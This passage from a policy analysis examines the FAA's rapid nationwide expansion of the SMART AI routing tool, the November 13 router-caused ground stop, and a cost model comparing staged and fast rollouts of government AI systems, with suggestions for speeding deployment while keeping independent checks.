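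Bedford also answered that a safety officer is embedded in the project. An embedded officer can learn the tool well and raise problems early. But if the officer reports to the people running the project, the role lacks what IEEE calls managerial independence and cannot replace an outside review.

Bedford said the FAA expanded SMART because aviation stakeholders wanted to test it on routes outside the capital region. As an example of the possible benefit, he described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, so 19 flights bound for Reagan National had to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around it. Delta and the airlines' trade association have praised the tool, although the October letter quotes airline officials who had said it was not yet "ready to immediately transform flight operations". Requests from airlines are evidence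 that they expect a benefit, but not that SMART met a standard.

Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, asked Bedford which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand. Bedford named no specific benchmark. He pointed to the safety officer and the separation from controllers' systems, which are precautions, not test results. Larsen said that if SMART really left controllers' procedures unchanged, aviation unions should be confirming it, but he was hearing the opposite from them.

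The FAA was still validating SMART with airlines at the time of the hearing. If the validation went badly, the FAA would have to withdraw the tool from the whole country instead of from a few regions.

### The ground stop of November 13

The failure started at a remote FAA site in El Dorado, Arkansas. L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the FAA's telecommunications network, was replacing an aging copper line with fiber. The job required a new router that lets older parts of the network communicate with newer digital equipment. Bedford's account to Congress, reported in WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*, and the details that the FAA had given to MeriTalk in November fit together as follows:

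1. On October 21, an L3Harris technician tried to install the router, failed and suspended the work.
2. On November 13, the technician returned and again had trouble configuring it. The main fiber line had a fault that he did not know about.
3. He "forced it through", in Bedford's words, which set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line.
4. The flood spread through the network. Older equipment received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable. The work also appeared to trigger problems in Amarillo, Texas, where crews had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier.
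5. From about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 en route centers, at times on both main and backup lines. The FAA stopped departures nationwide.
6. The FAA turned off the broadcasting function on the routers responsible and on about 60 similar ones, and L3Harris blocked the El Dorado and Amarillo sites. Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m.

Aircraft already in the air landed safely. The disruption led to more than 18,000 cancellations and affected more than 1.5 million passengers, according to Reuters' *US could face more serious aviation outages without immediate action, official says* (2026). The nationwide ground stop was the longest since the attacks of September 11, 2001.

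### Who was to blame

L3Harris says two types of router were incompatible and that a recent change from copper to fiber made the problem worse. It has asked the manufacturer to modify the software. Duffy told senators on December 2 that the router was sound and that L3Harris had configured and placed it incorrectly. Bedford blamed a "bad installation", but also said the failure exposed a "dormant vulnerability" in the network's design.

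All of these explanations could be partly right. If one badly installed router in Arkansas can disturb radar at 17 centers, the network has a design problem, whoever made the mistake. Duffy said L3Harris had not turned over its network logs from that day, while the company said FAA officials had been reviewing them at its headquarters since November 14, according to MeriTalk.

An Associated Press story in ABC News' *FAA leader to face Congress* (2026) reports that crews had installed the same type of router at least 68 times without any problems. By the rule of three, that record is still compatible with a failure rate as high as about 1 in 23. Even that figure is shaky because the installations were not independent, since each new router joined a network that contained the earlier ones.

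The best chance to prevent the ground stop came on October 21. A rule against repeating a failed installation without finding out why it failed would probably have led L3Harris to the faulty line. The FAA had introduced safeguards after a router problem in November 2009, but Bedford told lawmakers he did not think they had been effective. According to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*, the agency has halted installation of the new routers while it investigates and is reconsidering when to do such work, which crews at remote sites have typically done during the day.

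According to AVweb, the FAA rules out SMART as a contributor to the failure because the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. The agency benefits from that conclusion, but a router fault explains the failure well. L3Harris also blames the routers, even though it would gain from blaming something else.

Bedford also described the El Dorado job as routine equipment replacement, separate from the $12.5 billion overhaul, but this distinction is less convincing. He is right about the reason for the job, since the copper line was due to go out of service anyway. But the overhaul includes thousands of similar replacements, and a forced installation is equally dangerous to the network whichever budget pays for it. The FAA had moved about half of its copper lines to fiber by May and reported more than 70% by October 31.

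A master schedule could have shown managers that El Dorado was an unfinished job with an unexplained failure, and that they were about to expand SMART and repeat a failed network installation in the same week. It would not have revealed the fault in the fiber line.

### How the rollout compares with a staged one

The FAA did several things that a careful rollout requires. It started in one region before adding three more, used the tool only for advice, and left local managers free to refuse. It was more cautious than the FDA, which gave Elsa to every center within weeks.

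The FAA's main omission was that it did not publish an exit criterion. It also lost its comparison group on November 10, so analysts now have to compare the periods before and after the expansion, and the later period includes thousands of cancellations caused by the ground stop.

The FAA could still get a fair comparison by showing planners SMART's suggestions on a randomly chosen half of the coming days and running the tool in shadow mode on the others. Randomizing by day works better than by region, because a reroute in one center's airspace changes the traffic in the next. Delays vary a lot with the weather, so a two-month trial would detect only a fairly large effect.

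The division of roles is also weaker than it should be for a system of this importance:

| Role | Who appears to fill it for SMART | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Air Space Intelligence | None in this role, if others do the final tests |
| Tester | The FAA and airlines | No published results |
| Impact reviewer | An embedded safety officer, at most | Works inside the project |
| Accountable official | Bedford | Also champions the project |
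| Operator | FAA planners and local managers | Can refuse a suggestion, but it is unclear who can switch off the tool |

Bedford's position is the most worrying. Before the FAA chose a vendor, the aviation news outlet The Air Current reported that he was personally leading SMART and saw it as central to his plans for the airspace. An official in that position would find it hard to turn down an expansion. One question in the October letter was whether the FAA's air traffic organization had decided to launch or the department's leadership had directed the launch. If the leadership directed it, the people who run the service may have had little chance to refuse.

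Twenty-three House Democrats asked GAO on October 13 to audit SMART and the larger system it belongs to, including the FAA's safety assessments, performance standards, training and choice of first sites. They set no deadline, according to MeriTalk. On December 2, Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate how L3Harris managed the network and to audit the FAA's oversight of the company, which he admitted should have been better. That request concerns the network, so it may not produce evidence about SMART.

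A GAO audit would almost certainly finish after the 90 days end. The FAA could answer the central question much sooner by publishing what it measured in the first 50 days, what result it required before expanding, and when it set that requirement.

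## When does delay cost more than it protects?

The FAA could have finished SMART's 90-day evaluation before taking the tool nationwide, but waiting would have delayed its benefits. By the FAA's own estimate, the tool saved about 10 minutes on each of 180 flights around Washington in its first 50 days. If the whole country would have gained 20 times as much, waiting the remaining 40 days would have meant about 2,900 fewer reroutes and 480 more hours of flying. That is a small loss for a national system, but delay does much more harm elsewhere.

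### Old equipment and long queues

After a system outage shut down US airspace in 2023, FAA officials rated how well they could sustain each of their 138 air traffic control systems. They rated 51 unsustainable and 54 potentially unsustainable, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2024). Of these 105 systems, over three-quarters of the total, 58 were critical to safety or efficiency. An unsustainable rating meant a serious shortage of spare parts, too little money for upkeep and little or none for updates. GAO singled out 17 systems as especially concerning, one of them 50 years old. Replacements for 13 were due between 2030 and 2035, and the other four had no replacement project.

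The ratings measure parts and funding, so they do not show how likely an accident is. But old equipment does fail. On April 28, 2025, controllers handling flights into Newark lost contact with aircraft during an equipment blackout. NewsNation's *How antiquated tech is adding to the FAA’s problems* reports that nearly 20% of those controllers then took leave, so the failure also left the FAA short of staff.

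Slow planning adds to the danger. Eleven large FAA projects took an average of four years and seven months just to set their official cost and schedule. In its 2026 audit, GAO called faster modernization "critical" while criticizing the overhaul's planning. New equipment would not remove every risk. A contractor's mistake caused the 2023 shutdown, which delayed nearly 10,000 flights, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. The FAA still has a strong case for replacing its old radios and copper lines quickly, but it had a weaker case for hurrying SMART, because planners could have used their existing methods for another 40 days.

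Long waits for a decision also harm people. *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that 911,000 Americans were waiting for a first decision on a disability claim on September 30, 2026, and that these decisions took 185 days on average. Those figures imply roughly 150,000 decisions a month. If an AI tool could safely shorten the wait by a month, each month of further testing would deny that improvement to about 150,000 people, though many of their claims would fail anyway.

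Faster first decisions can also shift the wait to the appeal stage instead of shortening it. First decisions came 24 days sooner than a year earlier, but the number of people waiting for an appeal hearing rose from about 281,000 to 358,000. The figures do not show that faster decisions caused the rise, but a tool that speeds up wrongful refusals would add to the appeal queue.

### Why officials want to move faster

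OMB tells US agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and let officials throughout an agency accept risks, so that "swift action is possible". Lucy Poole of Australia's Digital Transformation Agency urged officials to "stop counting pilots and start scaling what works". Poole (2026) also warned that if governance is slow, staff will find workarounds that the organization cannot see. That risk may be the best practical argument for speed, because a caseworker who pastes claims into a public chatbot skips every stage of a rollout.

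The UK's experience supports part of the argument. Its departments ran promising pilots but found expansion "slow and resource intensive", according to the Government Digital Service (GDS) review *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026). Departments also repeated one another's work. Parliament's spending watchdog, the Public Accounts Committee, had warned of this in *Use of AI in government* (2025), which found no systematic way of sharing lessons from pilots. But cutting safety tests would not remove any of the obstacles GDS lists, which are procurement rules, unready data and difficulty showing value early.

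In 2026 the UK's technology department closed several AI pilots to speed up the replacement of old systems, which it called "our most urgent task". Modern, widely available products had already overtaken some of the pilots, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). Agencies that keep an old system while trying a new one pay for both, and the two often need the same experts.

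However, rapid progress in AI does not always favor a quick launch. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can deploy now, run a pilot or wait. A pilot beats waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Full deployment can become less attractive as AI improves faster, because the company may be stuck with a system that benefits little from the improvement. Early deployment becomes more attractive if the company can easily swap in a better AI model. Tewari works at a venture capital firm, and the analysis is not based on data, but the reasoning also applies to a public agency choosing a long contract.

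The best-known estimate of the harm from delay concerns self-driving cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) estimates that allowing the cars once they were just better than human drivers, instead of nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. The argument depends on knowing that the cars are already better. For a benefits tool, an agency usually needs the early stages of a rollout to find out whether the tool improves on the existing process.

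### A model of the trade-off

Computer Weekly reports that a committee of UK lawmakers has asked the government to measure the cost of not replacing old technology as well as the cost of replacing it. A simple model, using only illustrative figures, can do something similar for a staged rollout.

Suppose an agency handles N cases a week. It can launch an AI system for all of them, or first use it on a share f of cases for S weeks. The system has a serious fault with probability p. A faulty system does harm worth h per case, on average, and a sound one brings a benefit worth b per case. After a full launch, the agency needs D weeks to find the fault and stop the system.

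If the system is faulty, a full launch does harm worth h × N × D, while the stage limits the harm to h × f × N × S. Staging therefore saves, on average:

p × h × N × (D − f × S)

If the system is sound, staging withholds its benefit from the remaining cases for S weeks, which costs, on average:

(1 − p) × b × N × S × (1 − f)

With p = 10%, h = £2,000, b = £50, N = 10,000, f = 5% and S = D = 8, staging saves £15.2 million and costs £3.4 million. The saving and the cost are equal when p is about 2.4%. This break-even point is low because the harm per case is 40 times the benefit.

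Changing any one of several inputs makes a fast launch the better choice:

| Change to the example | Staging saves | Staging costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | £15.2 million | £3.4 million |
| The chance of a serious fault is 1% | £1.5 million | £3.8 million |
| The agency finds a fault within a week of a full launch | £1.2 million | £3.4 million |
| The average harm is £100 per case | £0.8 million | £3.4 million |
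| The stage lasts a year | £10.8 million | £22.2 million |

The harm figure, h, is the most doubtful because it is an average over every case a faulty system handles. An average of £2,000 fits a disaster such as Robodebt, which unlawfully claimed about A$4,000 per person. But if a fault costs 1 in 20 claimants £2,000 each and does not affect the others, the average is only £100, and staging is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above one in three.

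The last row shows the risk of pilots that never end. With the original figures, a stage that exposes 5% of cases causes more harm through delay than it prevents if it lasts longer than about 30 weeks.

### Where the model can mislead

The model includes harm only until the agency finds the fault. That is reasonable when the agency can quickly correct a late payment, but Michigan's claimants waited nearly nine years for a settlement. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows how much this matters, using a planner who chooses how widely to adopt AI in one period, sees whether harm appears, and then chooses again. If adoption is reversible, the planner may accept an expected loss at first to learn whether the AI is safe.

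Suppose the possible damage is 40 times the benefit and both periods matter equally. A planner who can learn nothing should adopt only if the chance of damage is below 2.5%. If the planner can learn and adoption is reversible, the limit rises to 4.9%. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption at the start makes sense only below about 1.3%, and a partial start is better for a range of chances above that. An agency that dismisses its experienced adjudicators or lets the old system lapse makes adoption harder to reverse.

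The simple model also assumes that the stage always reveals a fault. In Gans's model, the chance of noticing harm equals the share of cases exposed, which would be 5% here. The eight-week stage would then save nothing, because it would cause as much harm as it prevented. With the original figures, the stage needs at least a 26% chance of revealing the fault to be worthwhile.

Gans's assumption is too pessimistic for common faults. The stage covers 4,000 claims, so a fault that affects one claim in 1,000 would show up about four times if someone checks the claims. For a fault that affects one claim in 100,000, the chance of catching it during the stage is only about 4%. A full launch would produce such a case about once every ten weeks, so the agency would learn of the fault sooner, but a claimant would be harmed.

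Some harms take time to appear however many people use the system, as interval cancers did in the Swedish screening trial. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a society that learns about risks over time and conclude that it is best to adopt a technology slowly at first and then faster. Their disagreement with Gans is largely about how people learn. Faster deployment helps reveal faults that show up only in use, but when faults take time to appear, it mostly adds to the number of people exposed. Public systems usually have both kinds of fault.

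The people who estimate p, h and b often want the launch. In the example, a 2% chance of a fault favors launching at once and a 3% chance favors waiting, but nobody can estimate it that precisely. Flattering comparisons can also arise easily. The Social Security Administration measured its backlog first against a 2024 peak and later against the end of the 2024 fiscal year. Both comparisons showed a large fall, although the backlog had grown by about 26,000 in the latest year.

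One response is to have the independent reviewer estimate p and h while the project team estimates b. Another is to limit how fast the project may grow, whatever its sponsors believe. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that gains more from a technology than society does, or suffers less from its harms, and cannot reverse its expansion. A regulator caps the technology's scale in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. The company may expand more slowly than the cap allows, and tends to do so when it privately learns something worrying. In the model, this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the company knows or exactly what it wants. An agency dealing with a vendor seems to be in a similar position, though a real regulator would still have to choose the cap.

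*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, adds that general-purpose AI is easy to adopt partly because adopters can skip the development work that used to make them confront accuracy and bias. A police force can start using a chatbot before anyone has gathered evidence about it, so the estimates may not exist.

Finally, the model adds up gains and losses without accounting for who bears them. If an AI system saves each of 10,000 claimants £50 and wrongly costs 200 of them £2,000 each, the net gain is £100,000, but 200 people may be unable to pay their rent. Delay also harms some claimants more than others. Researchers interviewed 52 people at 32 nonprofits about US disability benefits. IBTimes UK's *Social Security Chaos as 7,100 Sacked Workers Leave Disability Claims in Purgatory* reports that interviewees said both longer waits and greater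 reliance on automated systems had led some applicants to give up. An agency should therefore estimate the harm of waiting and the harm of faults separately for the claimants least able to absorb either.

### Moving faster without losing the check

Under this model, the benefits agency's staging plan forgoes the equivalent of about 38 weeks of full use before every office has the tool, worth £17.0 million at the figures above. If the early stages reveal any serious fault by the end of the advisory stage, they save £14.4 million, so on these figures the plan loses slightly more than it saves.

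The agency can shorten the delay by overlapping the stages with work that a fast launch would need anyway. It could replay closed claims while it negotiates the contract, and run the first six weeks of shadow mode while it trains staff. Offices would get the tool 12 weeks sooner, and the cost of staging would fall to £11.6 million without dropping any tests. The main risk is that the vendor changes the system after the early tests and the agency has to repeat some of them.

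Review can overlap with development too. Poole recommends bringing together technology staff, assurance staff and the people who understand the work "while the design can still change". This doesn't lengthen the schedule, as long as a separate team still runs the final test.

Limits on scope can sometimes replace delay. A rule like Wisconsin's, which let the AI approve claims but not refuse them, lowers h from the first day. The FAA could have deployed SMART nationwide only for reroutes into airspace with spare capacity and full controller staffing, and waited for more evidence before using it in crowded areas. Software or managers have to enforce the limit, because staff under pressure will stretch one that exists only in the guidance.

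An agency can also expand its use of an AI system based on evidence instead of a fixed schedule. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) and *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) describe this approach for software companies. The company decides in advance how much harm it will tolerate, then uses the results to expand use as fast as it can without exceeding that limit.

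Suppose the benefits agency will risk about ten mixed-up wage records at each step, and at first assumes that up to one claim in ten could have this fault, so it starts with 100 claims. If a program checks them all and finds no mix-ups, the rule of three puts the rate below 3%, so the next step can cover about 330 claims. If those are clean, the next can cover about 1,400, and the one after that about 6,200. All four steps together use less than a week's claims. The method works this quickly only for faults that a program can detect at once. To detect a wrong denial, the agency would have to wait for the panel to decide the claim again or for the claimant to appeal.
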